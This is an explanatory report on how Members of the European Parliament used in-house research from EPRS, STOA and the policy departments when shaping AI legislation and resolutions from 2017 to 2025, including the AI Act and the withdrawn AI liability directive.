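# How Members of the European Parliament use the Parliament's own research on AI

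## What is EPRS, and how does its research reach an MEP working on AI?

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is the in-house research department of the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union's legislature. It is part of Parliament's permanent administration and writes for the 720 Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), their staff, and the committees where MEPs do most of their legislative work. It has covered artificial intelligence for about a decade. In that time Parliament has passed several resolutions on AI, as well as a 2017 resolution asking for civil law rules on robotics. It also adopted a position on the AI Act, which became law in 2024, and another in 2026 on amending the Act. EPRS and neighbouring units published research on many of the same questions. It is harder to establish how much MEPs used this research, partly because much of the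 contact between researchers and MEPs' offices is private.

### How Parliament forms a position

Most EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament assigns the proposal to a lead committee, and other committees may add opinions. The lead committee picks one of its members as rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's text and later negotiates it. The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the proposal. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, because the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) committees shared the lead.

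A rapporteur's draft is mostly a list of amendments, with the Commission's wording on one side and the proposed replacement on the other. Other MEPs then table their own amendments, sometimes thousands. The rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs merge what they can into compromise amendments, the committee votes, and then Parliament votes in plenary. Parliament's negotiators then meet the Commission and the Council, which represents the national governments, in closed talks called trilogues. If they reach a deal, Parliament and the Council each vote on it.

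A bill can go through three readings, but the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, a review of 2019 to 2024, reports that early agreements are the trend and that no bill has gone to a third reading for over ten years. A study that appears after the committee has settled its amendments therefore has few chances left to change them.

Parliament also takes positions when the Commission has not proposed a law. An own-initiative report sets out a committee's views on a subject and is not binding. In a legislative-initiative report, Parliament formally asks the Commission to propose a law. The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) wrote the 2017 robotics resolution as a legislative-initiative report, and a special committee on AI (AIDA) wrote an own-initiative report between 2020 and 2022. MEPs drafting either kind of report have no Commission text to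 amend, which probably leaves more room for ideas from studies.

### Who does research inside Parliament

Parliament created EPRS on 1 November 2013 by merging several support services, according to EPRS's *About* page. It has four directorates. The Members' Research Service writes for MEPs, individually and collectively, while the Directorate for Impact Assessment and Foresight works mainly with committees. The other two run the library and manage resources. Together they produce nearly 1,000 research publications a year. EPRS promises "independent, objective and authoritative" analysis in its mission statement and says its work contributes to Parliament's "effectiveness and influence". These aims can conflict when EPRS assesses whether something Parliament wants is worthwhile.

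STOA, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, is older than EPRS. It grew out of a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr, which Parliament adopted in October 1985, according to STOA's *History and mission*. The Panel's 27 MEPs decide which studies and events to pursue, and officials in a unit of EPRS run the projects. In October 2024 the Panel reappointed Christian Ehler, a German member of the centre-right EPP group, as its chair for two and a half years, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament’s Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024).

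The policy departments, which are not part of EPRS, are a third source. Each of their units serves a fixed set of committees. The European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees* lists one unit for IMCO and another for both LIBE and JURI. A committee's coordinators, the MEPs who speak for each political group in it, decide which outside studies to request, and the department finds the researchers and oversees the work. In the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), MEPs welcomed the creation of four thematic directorates-general, and the policy departments now appear under matching names. Most AI studies from before that change carry older names, such as "Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs".

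EPRS, STOA and the policy departments are easy to confuse because Parliament puts all their publications on a single Think Tank website. STOA's staff work within EPRS, so STOA studies carry the EPRS name. STOA and the policy departments both hire academics to write for them, and the EPRS blog carries guest posts from a policy department. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a much-cited 2016 study for JURI, came from a policy department. The reference code usually shows whether a document came from a policy department or from EPRS or STOA. EPRS and STOA documents have codes beginning with "EPRS", while studies from the policy departments for internal policies long had codes beginning with "IPOL".

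### What EPRS offers, and when it arrives

MEPs can put questions to EPRS directly through its Members' Hotline. Hiller's *EPRS first, Google second*, an undated set of slides from his time as EPRS director for impact assessment and foresight, describes the hotline as an "Ask-Me-Anything service" that gives confidential answers to individual MEPs. EPRS does not publish the answers, so there is no AI example to cite.

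Hiller's slides also show how hard the service works to get MEPs to use it. Staff visit offices that have not used the Hotline for more than six months. Hiller wanted colleagues to look for chances to brief an MEP orally just after the MEP receives a file and before they write amendments. He described training for political group staff as "a back door to a Member's office". The slides show what EPRS was trying to do and suggest that its managers did not take MEPs' attention for granted, but they do not show that any AI rapporteur had such an oral briefing.

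EPRS publishes briefings that follow bills through the legislative procedure, in a series called "EU Legislation in Progress", without waiting for an MEP to request them. On the series' web page, EPRS promises "systematic and automatic analysis" of every substantial proposal at every stage. Each briefing explains what the bill would change and what the law was before, and sets out the views of stakeholders, national parliaments and the EU's two advisory committees. The series includes a briefing titled *Artificial intelligence act*. EPRS also tracks each file in an online tool, the Legislative Train Schedule, which it updates every month. The briefings and the tool are available to everyone, including lobbyists and journalists. They may be the quickest way for an MEP outside the lead committee to learn about a file. A rapporteur who has worked on the bill for months probably needs them less.

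Initial appraisals also come without a request, but their purpose is narrower. When the Commission proposes a significant law, it normally publishes an impact assessment, a study of the problem, the options and their likely effects. EPRS checks the quality of that assessment at the start of Parliament's work and sends its findings to the lead committee and the committees giving opinions. *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The analysts ask seven questions, including whether the Commission defined the problem, offered real alternatives and compared them properly. They then examine the consultation and data, the Commission's response to criticism from its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, and whether the bill matches the assessment. In the 2025 review, they scored each of these ten dimensions from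 1 to 5.

A committee can learn from an initial appraisal that the Commission's evidence is thin, but not what to put in the law, because the appraisal "does not attempt to deal with the substance of the proposal" (EPRS, 2017). EPRS appraised the impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, but it does not appraise every impact assessment. Anglmayer and colleagues counted 203 Commission assessments between December 2019 and November 2024 and reviewed EPRS appraisals of 143 of them, citing limits of time and staff. Some bills also have no impact assessment for EPRS to appraise. The European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* reports that the Commission published 59 of 130 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure without one in 2023, and 26 of 31 in 2024.

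If an appraisal exposes a gap, the committee can ask EPRS to fill it with a complementary impact assessment. Committees can also request a substitute for a missing assessment, or a study of the effects of Parliament's own major amendments. EPRS produces all of these only on request, and they arrive in the middle of the procedure. Dunne and Eisele, both Parliament officials, wrote in *Ex-ante impact assessment in the EU* (2020) that such work has to meet "usually tight time constraints". On AI, JURI requested a complementary impact assessment of the AI liability directive, which EPRS published in 2024. Such requested work is more likely than any other EPRS product on a bill to bear directly on a rapporteur's choices, because the committee has named the questions it wants answered.

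A European added value assessment comes earlier, before the Commission has proposed anything, and accompanies a committee's legislative-initiative report. It estimates what EU action would bring and what EPRS's *Expertise for better law-making* page calls "the costs of non-action". *An EU mechanism on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights* (van Ballegooij and Evas, 2016) did this for a LIBE report, and Evas later wrote *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The committee has usually decided by this stage that it wants a law, so a finding that EU action is worthwhile will rarely surprise the people who requested the assessment. The assessment can still affect how strong the case looks and which version of the law MEPs ask for.

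STOA studies are not timed to any bill. One can appear a year before the Commission's proposal and introduce MEPs to a subject, or after amendments have been tabled. Any MEP or body of Parliament may propose a project, and the STOA Panel chooses which ones to carry out. *The ethics of artificial intelligence: Issues and initiatives* (2020) is typical in its breadth. The studies are available to all MEPs, and they often reach a rapporteur through an MEP who sits on both the Panel and the committee.

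### Who else a rapporteur listens to

Hiller said EPRS wanted MEPs' offices to develop "a reflex" of starting their research with its material. His title names one competitor, but there are many others. An MEP's own assistants read the file every day and draft much of what goes out under the MEP's name. Political group advisers know what the group will vote for. The committee secretariat's permanent officials handle procedure and help with drafting. Academics write to rapporteurs and speak at hearings. Lobbyists from both industry and campaign groups often send ready-made amendments, which EPRS briefings do not provide and which an overworked office can copy with little effort.

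Unlike the other sources, the Commission wrote the bill and the impact assessment supporting it. Its officials also attend the trilogues and can explain or defend each clause. Parliament has committed to taking full account of the Commission's impact assessments, so even a sceptical rapporteur begins with the Commission's description of the problem.

Information also passes between these channels. An assistant may read an EPRS briefing and pass on one paragraph of it, a group adviser may have taken EPRS training, and the academic who writes a STOA study may separately advise a rapporteur. A rapporteur may therefore get an idea from EPRS without knowing its source.

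### What counts as evidence of use

Five kinds of evidence in the public record or in scholarship can help show whether research reached the people who wrote a text. They appear here from strongest to weakest, based on how well each one shows this on its own.

1. A citation. Parliament's resolutions open with a list of documents, each introduced by "having regard to". The European Parliament (2026) cited a study by one of its policy departments in this way in a resolution on the quality of EU lawmaking. A citation proves that the drafters knew of the study and chose to name it. It does not prove that they followed it, and they may have added it to support a view they already held.
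2. A committee's request. This proves that the committee wanted the work and shows when. It does not show that the rapporteur read the result. The request may even have come from MEPs who disagreed with the rapporteur. Routine products have no request behind them at all.
3. Interviews with MEPs and staff. Only interviews can reach private use. But people forget where they learned things, and an MEP may prefer to credit a neutral research service over a lobbyist.
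4. Matching wording. If an unusual phrase or figure appears first in a study and then in an amendment, borrowing is likely. Common phrases prove nothing, because both texts may draw on a third. The influence can also run the other way: EPRS updates its briefings as a bill advances, so a late edition may be repeating Parliament's position.
5. The service's own claims. EPRS devotes parts of its review of the 2019–2024 term to the "uptake" of its research and to direct references to its studies. It is well placed to know who asked for what. It also has an obvious interest in looking useful.

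None of these alone shows that a study changed what Parliament decided. The case would be strongest if a committee asked for a study, the study made a specific recommendation that no other source had made, the recommendation appeared in the rapporteur's next draft, and someone involved confirmed the link.

Citations are also more common in some AI files than in others. A resolution opens with a list of documents, but an amendment to a bill does not, and a rapporteur need not explain where each change came from. The work of JURI and AIDA will therefore tend to look better grounded in research than the AI Act, even if MEPs used EPRS equally for both. Confidential answers widen the gap, because an MEP could have consulted the Hotline every week during the AI Act negotiations without any public document mentioning it. A missing citation therefore does not show whether research was used.

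## What did JURI and AIDA do with the studies they requested and cited?

The link between research and text is clearest in the oldest case, in 2017, when STOA's staff helped write part of the resolution that Parliament adopted. In later cases, MEPs had often settled their position before the research came out, or they cited so many studies that it is hard to tell what any one of them contributed to the text.

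### The 2017 robotics resolution

JURI first set up a working group. According to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* page, the group put MEPs in touch with academic experts to prepare for civil law rules. It met in March, June and September 2016.

In the same year, STOA published a study on the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", which are networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world. The study was meant to help MEPs anticipate concerns about these technologies (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, *How will robots change our lives?*, 2016). The researchers worked in three phases and looked as far ahead as 2050, according to *CPS for community security and safety* (2016), a paper from the project.

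JURI and its rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, used STOA's foresight study as more than background reading. It is the only piece of research in the list of documents that opens the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). According to Recital W, STOA's unit in EPRS also helped draw up the "Charter on Robotics" in the annex. The charter consists of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

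MEPs acknowledged in the adopted text that researchers had helped to write part of it, which is stronger evidence than a citation. It does not show who thought of a charter, or how much MEPs changed STOA's wording. The charter was also separate from the civil liability rules, which MEPs named in the resolution as the place to start. The link between those rules and STOA is weak. MEPs asked the Commission to define "cyber physical systems", a term used in the study, but engineers had already used it for years.

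On liability, JURI had the policy-department study *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, in which Nathalie Nevejans advised against giving robots legal personality. The study came out in October 2016, four months before the vote, but the resolution does not cite it and asks the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". In 2020 Parliament cited the study and decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Nevejans may have helped to change MEPs' minds, but the idea of electronic persons had drawn plenty of other criticism by then.

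Research for Delvaux's resolution continued after Parliament adopted it. In August 2019, two and a half years after the vote, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2019) described a study of robotics, liability and insurance that its European Added Value Unit had prepared "in support of" the resolution.

### The October 2020 resolutions on liability and ethics

JURI next wrote two legislative-initiative reports on AI. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, was rapporteur on liability, and Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Social Democrat, was rapporteur on ethics. EPRS wrote a European added value assessment for each report.

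Both assessments came late, less than a month before Parliament voted on the two reports on 20 October 2020. Voss's draft of the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is dated 4 May. He presented it to JURI on 12 May, according to the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), whose title shows that he had already chosen his central idea. EPRS released the liability assessment on 25 September (*EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*) and the ethics assessment on 28 September (*EPRS' new study on ethical aspects of AI and robotics*). EPRS may have shared findings with JURI before releasing the assessments, but there is no public evidence that it did.

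The European Parliament's resolution would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault. These systems would be on a fixed list, which the Commission would review at least every six months, and their operators would have to carry insurance. For all other systems, courts would presume the operator was at fault unless the operator showed it had met its duty of care. Voss's report capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for serious immaterial harm causing economic loss, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high risk technologies based on artificial intelligence should be strictly monitored*. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote.

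This scheme's distinction between "frontend" and "backend" operators came from outside Parliament. In the resolution, a frontend operator controls a system's use and benefits from it, while a backend operator keeps defining its features and provides essential support. The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had used the same terms in a November 2019 report that the resolution cites. Because the terms are so unusual, their reuse is better evidence of borrowing than anything that connects the resolution to EPRS.

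MEPs cited three in-house works: the added value assessment, Nevejans's study, and a STOA "policy briefing" on robotics from June 2016. The footnote for the briefing links to an annex of the cyber-physical systems study, so MEPs drew on the same project as in 2017.

The liability assessment estimated that EU action would bring €54.8 billion in benefits by 2030 through extra research and development in AI, or €498.3 billion with broader effects included. Most of the larger figure therefore depends on which effects are attributed to liability rules. Neither figure appears in the resolution's recitals or numbered paragraphs.

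The ethics assessment offers a better test because it compared two kinds of EU action with each other and with doing nothing (Evas, 2020, *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*). A "uniform" approach would harmonise the law closely across the EU, while a "coordinated" approach would share responsibility between the EU and national governments and leave countries more flexibility.

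| By 2030, compared with no EU action | Uniform | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Additional GDP | €221.8 billion | €294.9 billion |
| Additional jobs | 3.3 million | 4.6 million |

The consultancy Ecorys produced these figures with a model of the whole economy. Because there was little data on how ethics rules affect the economy, Ecorys asked a small group of experts how EU action would affect labour, demand, investment and productivity, and fed their answers into the model. It projected a 9.3% rise in construction employment under the coordinated approach, which is hard to believe as an effect of rules on AI ethics. Evas called the results "only initial, indicative", and said that the preference for coordination came largely from the experts' answers. Of the five effects that she compared without giving them money values, the uniform approach did better on legal certainty, access to data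 across the EU, Europe's competitive position and the spread of EU values, and coordination did better only on public acceptance of AI.

JURI's report, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), falls between the two options. JURI asks for an EU regulation with common obligations for high-risk AI, which is close to the uniform approach, the option with the lower projected gains. It also asks each country to appoint a supervisory authority, with coordination at EU level, which looks more like the other option. The report cites five STOA works but not Evas's assessment. Parliament adopted the resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

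JURI could still use Evas's main conclusion, that either kind of EU action would be better than none. She had taken part of her argument from JURI itself, quoting the explanatory statement from its draft report on robotics to show that the EU had the power to legislate.

The AI Act later cited the ethics resolution in a footnote, which one online copy of the Act places under *Recital (5)*. The Commission did not propose AI liability rules until September 2022.

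### AIDA's 2022 report

AIDA, the special committee that Tudorache chaired, made Voss its rapporteur. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) has 304 numbered paragraphs and cites far more in-house research than the earlier texts. Its preamble lists 32 works: 15 labelled EPRS, 11 from the Directorate-General for Internal Policies (which then housed the policy departments) and six of AIDA's own working papers.

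At least two of the EPRS labels are wrong. Gloria González Fuster's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement*, written for LIBE, and Philipp Maume's study of robo-advisors (automated investment services), written for the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee, both came from policy departments. Correcting these labels gives 13 works each for EPRS and the policy departments. Even the people who drafted Parliament's own report confused its research services, so a count of citations can easily credit EPRS with other units' work.

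The footnotes are more useful than the preamble because they attach a source to a particular claim. Only two cite Parliament's own research, both in paragraph 37, on climate. AIDA cited a policy-department study for the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030, and an AIDA working paper for an estimate that digital technologies could save ten times the emissions they cause. No footnote in the numbered paragraphs cites EPRS work. AIDA cited a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research on AI's effect on jobs, and Deutsche Bank on public investment in the US and China.

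A study can influence a text without being cited, so citations alone don't show whether AIDA used one. STOA's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021) grouped its policy options under five headings: the technology, the people who create deepfakes, their circulation, their targets and their audience. AIDA mentioned deepfakes in three paragraphs. It warned that they make people doubt all digital content and called for attention to transparency (paragraph 55), discussed platforms that spread them and asked for strong transparency obligations (paragraph 91), and called for digital education to cover them (paragraph 209). These paragraphs overlap with the study on circulation and audience, but they don't mention help for the people deepfakes target or follow the study's five-part structure. Many people were making the same points in 2021, so the overlap is poor evidence that AIDA borrowed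 from the study.

AIDA's text overlaps even less with EPRS's *Regulating facial recognition in the EU*. AIDA discussed biometric data and mass surveillance in paragraphs 87 to 89, but the words "facial recognition" appear only in the preamble, as part of the study's title.

The wording on liability is easier to trace. According to paragraph 146, there is "no need for a complete revision of well-functioning liability regimes", but high-risk AI should be subject to strict liability and compulsory insurance, and other AI to presumed fault. Most of this repeats the 2020 resolution, in places almost word for word. The preamble also cites the EPRS liability assessment, but Voss had been rapporteur on both reports and could reuse Parliament's agreed language.

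In-house work most clearly influenced the structure of AIDA's report. The committee built its analysis around six case studies: health, the Green Deal, external policy and security, competitiveness, the labour market and democracy. Each has a matching AIDA working paper from the first half of 2021. The committee also held hearings on these subjects, so the papers may have reflected its agenda as much as they shaped it. Eight of the 11 works that AIDA credited to the policy departments' directorate date from May to July 2021, which suggests that much of that research was also done for the committee.

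AIDA approved the report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and Benifei and Tudorache both voted for it. The plenary adopted it by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed liability rules that differed from Parliament's scheme. Parliament had asked for a regulation, which applies directly in every country, with strict liability for high-risk AI. The Commission chose a directive, which countries write into their own law, and tried to make it easier for victims to prove fault and its link to the damage. It published its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) alongside the proposal.

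JURI, again with Voss as rapporteur, asked EPRS for a complementary impact assessment. According to *Tackling AI liability*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the request also followed stakeholders' criticism of the proposal. Parliament published the study two years after the proposal, on 19 September 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published results of complementary impact assessment on the Proposal for a Directive*).

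Philipp Hacker, an outside academic, wrote the study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2024). He found that the Commission had explored too few policy options and cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. He wanted the directive to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software. He also discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability. His most ambitious recommendation was to replace the directive with a regulation on liability for all software, so that companies and victims would not face different rules in each country.

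Voss already agreed with the study's main points. Hacker took strict liability seriously and preferred a regulation, as Voss had since 2020. The study could still give Voss new arguments, and on software liability it went beyond his earlier report.

There is little public evidence of how Voss used Hacker's study. IMCO, which was preparing an opinion for JURI, debated the directive on 28 January 2025, and Voss came to defend it. In Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he argues that the EU has 27 different liability laws and could perhaps combine them. That fits Hacker's concern about fragmentation, but Voss's 2020 report had made the same case, and nobody in the article mentions the study. Voss also said he would consider dropping the directive if it could not add value for businesses, consumers or countries.

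The directive's opponents questioned whether it should exist. Kosma Złotowski of the conservative ECR group, who was drafting IMCO's opinion, proposed rejecting it because he first wanted to see how the EU's revised Product Liability Directive worked. Jorge Martín Frías, from the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, blamed Europe's weakness in innovation on its habit of regulating. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary" and said that many stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive.

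Hahn had sat on AIDA and voted for its 2022 report, which said that liability law needed adjusting and asked for strict liability. Voting for a 304-paragraph report does not commit an MEP to every paragraph, and the EU had since updated its product liability rules. Still, her example shows that an earlier position of Parliament, even with a long list of studies behind it, did little to commit MEPs to a particular law.

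Hacker's study was poorly suited to answering these objections. He argued that the Commission had analysed the options badly and that the law should cover more. An MEP who thought the existing rules were enough would probably have seen a wider law as worse. A case in which AI had injured someone and existing law had left them without compensation would have answered Hahn more directly.

Two weeks after the debate, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It completed the withdrawal later that year, over Voss's objections. A better impact assessment could not have done much to change the Commission's judgement about the chances of a deal. The Commission can also withdraw its own proposal while Parliament is still working on it, and it announced this withdrawal almost four months before Voss's draft report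 was due on 4 June 2025. That report would have been the natural place to look for Hacker's recommendations.

JURI kept working on the subject and in July 2025 received a new study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), this time through a policy department. Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. This is simpler than Parliament's 2020 resolution, which would have made all operators of a system jointly liable, but the basic idea is the one Voss brought to JURI in May 2020. MEPs had no proposal left to amend, so those who wanted to act on the study would have to ask the Commission for a new one.

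## Did Benifei, Tudorache and their committees draw on EPRS and STOA for the AI Act?

Benifei and Tudorache mentioned neither EPRS nor STOA when they explained the changes they wanted to the AI Act, though they may have used both. The best evidence of in-house research in their text is the unusual term "biometrics-based data", which came from a policy department.

### What the rapporteurs said about their sources

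The European Parliament (2022) published the draft report, which contains 309 amendments, on 20 April 2022. Like other reports on bills, it opens by listing the Commission's proposal, some treaty articles and the procedural steps. In a three-page explanatory statement at the end, the rapporteurs describe their main changes without naming EPRS, STOA or any study.

Benifei and Tudorache do name other sources. They say most of their clarifications about datasets and the division of responsibilities "take into account concerns expressed by industry". They modelled a new enforcement mechanism on the Digital Services Act and took their definition of a "widespread infringement" from a 2017 regulation on consumer protection. Nine months after STOA's study of deepfakes, they also wanted to treat deepfakes of real people as high-risk AI, but the only reason they gave was the "potential for deception".

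The committees' final report, which the European Parliament (2023) published on 22 May 2023, has 771 amendments and almost the same explanatory statement as the draft. The rapporteurs kept the sentence describing a "draft Report" of points on which they "could easily agree". The committees had added rules for foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, but the rapporteurs did not update the statement to explain them. The statement therefore does not show what research, if any, informed the last year of work.

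MEPs added citations of two documents to the bill's preamble, an opinion from the European Central Bank and a joint opinion from the EU's data protection authorities. EU laws normally cite such formal opinions. They don't cite research papers, so the absence of EPRS there is little evidence that MEPs didn't use its research.

Some of the report's new wording clearly came from another committee. In June 2022 the Industry, Research and Energy Committee, whose rapporteur was Eva Maydell, proposed a recital about the "gaps and barriers blocking the potential of the digital transformation", such as a shortage of skilled workers and a lack of investment. IMCO and LIBE used nearly the same sentence in their report, along with part of the industry committee's recital on "low-risk industrial solutions". Influence from EPRS briefings would be harder to spot than copying between MEPs, because the briefings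 contain no ready-made amendments.

Benifei's one remark that could be read as a request to EPRS was probably about a duty in the law itself. At the committees' debate on 11 May 2022, he said he would ask for an "impact study" to take better account of vulnerable people, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. The draft already referred to a fundamental rights impact assessment by public authorities that use high-risk AI, and the committees later added rules for such assessments in a new Article 29a.

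### What EPRS had published by then

EPRS had plenty of material ready before the draft report, and less that was new in the year before Parliament's vote.

| Date | EPRS and STOA research | Progress of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| July 2021 | Initial appraisal of the Commission's impact assessment | |
| September 2021 | Analysis of facial recognition | |
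| November 2021 | Briefing on the bill | |
| December 2021 | STOA study of biometrics | |
| April 2022 | | Rapporteurs' draft report |
| March 2023 | Note on general-purpose AI | |
| May 2023 | | Committees adopt their report |
| June 2023 | Updated briefing and a note on Parliament's position | Parliament adopts its position; trilogues begin |
| December 2023 | | Trilogues end in a deal |

Two months before the draft, EPRS gathered its work into a reading list, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The list included the initial appraisal by Hubert Dalli, the facial recognition analysis, the bill briefing and three older STOA works, one of them a short note on whether AI needs new metaphors. EPRS left out STOA's new biometrics study, which had policy options for the bill itself and was the STOA work most useful for writing amendments.

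Tudorache was not yet a rapporteur when the first three publications came out. In *Artificial intelligence act*, Madiega (2021) named only Benifei as rapporteur and IMCO as the provisional lead committee. Hiller wanted EPRS to brief MEPs when they received a file, but EPRS had published its main early work on the bill before Tudorache received his.

The briefing overlaps with the draft report in several places. According to EPRS's summary in the reading list, stakeholders and experts wanted a longer list of prohibited AI systems and stronger enforcement and redress. The rapporteurs then proposed to ban predictive policing, give the Commission new enforcement powers and add a chapter on remedies. But EPRS was reporting other people's requests, and those people could also contact the rapporteurs directly.

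The note on general-purpose AI came out about six weeks before the committees voted, when the rapporteurs were already working on rules for such models. It could have helped other MEPs catch up, but it came late for shaping the basic approach.

The June 2023 publications were clearly meant for a wider audience. *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (EPRS, 2023) states that the committees backed the report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and that the Council settled its position in December 2022. The updated briefing, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, wrongly gives the Council's date as December 2021. The slip is small, but a rapporteur about to negotiate with the Council would already have known the right date.

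### Remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means using people's bodies or behaviour to recognise them at a distance, for example by matching faces on a street camera against a police database. The Commission proposed to ban police from doing this live in public spaces, with exceptions that national governments could authorise. The ban did not cover searches of recorded footage. *Remote biometric identification*, by the campaign group EDRi, described these searches as far more common.

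*Regulating facial recognition in the EU* (Madiega and Mildebrath, 2021) explained the Commission's proposal and reported that some critics wanted stricter rules, including an outright ban, so it would be hard to credit EPRS's own analysts with what Parliament did next. The STOA study is a better test of influence because it set out its own options. Gloria González Fuster and Michalina Nadolna Peeters wrote the study, which covered biometric categorisation and emotion recognition as well as identification, according to LSTS's *New study on biometrics & AI by STOA*. Digital Policy Alert lists five options, which the table compares with what the rapporteurs and their committees proposed.

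| STOA's option | Rapporteurs' draft, April 2022 | Committees' report, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve how new AI systems become "high-risk" | Commission could add new areas to the high-risk list | Commission could add or change areas |
| Ban certain uses of live facial recognition | No change to the Commission's text | Ban all live identification in public spaces |
| Treat identification from recordings like live identification | No change | Allow it only for police, with a judge's approval |
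| Set EU-wide safeguards for live identification | No change | Full ban instead |
| Ban sorting people into sensitive categories from biometric data | Wider definition of such systems, but no ban | Ban |

The draft has almost nothing in common with the study on identification because the rapporteurs disagreed. Researchers at Grenoble's AI-Regulation Chair collected their public remarks in *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe*. Benifei said he personally favoured a ban on facial recognition, while Tudorache said, "I don't believe in an outright ban", and wanted the right rules instead. STOA's options, a ban on some uses and safeguards for others, might have given them a compromise, but they left the subject out of the draft even though the study had been available for four months.

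Other MEPs pushed for the change. In May 2022, several Social Democrats announced that they would table amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces, Agence Europe reported. In JURI, the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed removing all the exceptions for police, while Voss argued that a complete ban would ignore benefits such as tracking down criminals. The committees sided with the supporters of a ban. Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* reports that their text banned live facial recognition in public places and allowed searches of old footage only after a judge had approved them. This is stricter on live identification than STOA's options. It is also less strict on recordings than on live video, whereas STOA had suggested treating the two alike.

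The calls for a ban also predated the STOA study. The Grenoble researchers traced EDRi's demand for a ban on biometric mass surveillance to May 2020. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features in publicly accessible spaces, and listed faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes. Parliament made a very similar demand in a non-binding resolution that October. The resolution's list of features, given in Digital Watch's *European Parliament calls for ban on automated recognition in public spaces*, has gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice in the same order, so MEPs very likely took the wording from the authorities.

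MEPs who wanted a ban also had their own research. The Greens commissioned a study of biometric surveillance, and Saskia Bricmont, a Green MEP, used it to call for "a clear ban" in a press release that Statewatch (2021) published in October. The following month, 123 civil society organisations issued nine recommendations for the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch's *Joint statement draft AI Act* later compared the draft report with those recommendations. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which had advised MEPs directly, said in "European Parliament embraces ICCL recommendations" (ICCL, 2022) that MEPs had taken up many of its key amendments. This is weak evidence too, because campaigners like to claim victories, but they could at least point to specific amendments.

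Parliament did not get its full ban. The Council wanted exceptions for police, and the final Act allows live identification for purposes such as finding victims of trafficking or preventing a terrorist attack, usually with approval from a judge or an independent authority. This made the law closer to STOA's options than Parliament's position had been. STOA's study probably had little influence on that either, since the Commission had proposed exceptions eight months before it appeared and national governments had their own reasons for wanting them.

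### "Biometrics-based data"

One phrase in the draft report is much easier to trace. EU data protection law defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software that guesses someone's mood from their face or pulse may not identify anyone, so it can fall outside rules that depend on this definition.

In an August 2021 study of biometric recognition, Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller recommended a new legal category called "biometrics-based data" for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (Digital Watch, *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling*). JURI and the Petitions Committee had requested the study (eucrim, *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*). It came from the Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs (JD Supra, *European Parliament publishes briefing*), so it was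 not an EPRS study.

Eight months later, Benifei and Tudorache put "biometrics-based data" in their draft. They defined it as data from processing a person's physical, physiological or behavioural signals, such as facial expressions, pulse or gait, whether or not the data can identify the person. They added the term to the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the two uses the study had named. In 2022 the Grenoble researchers still described the term as new and emerging.

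The rapporteurs very likely borrowed the phrase from the policy department's study, because the phrase is rare, the study came first, and they used it to solve the same problem. It could have reached them through JURI, an assistant or a campaigner, and their written justification mentions only the new definition, without a source. STOA's biometrics study made a similar criticism of the law's focus on identification, but it appeared four months after the policy department's study.

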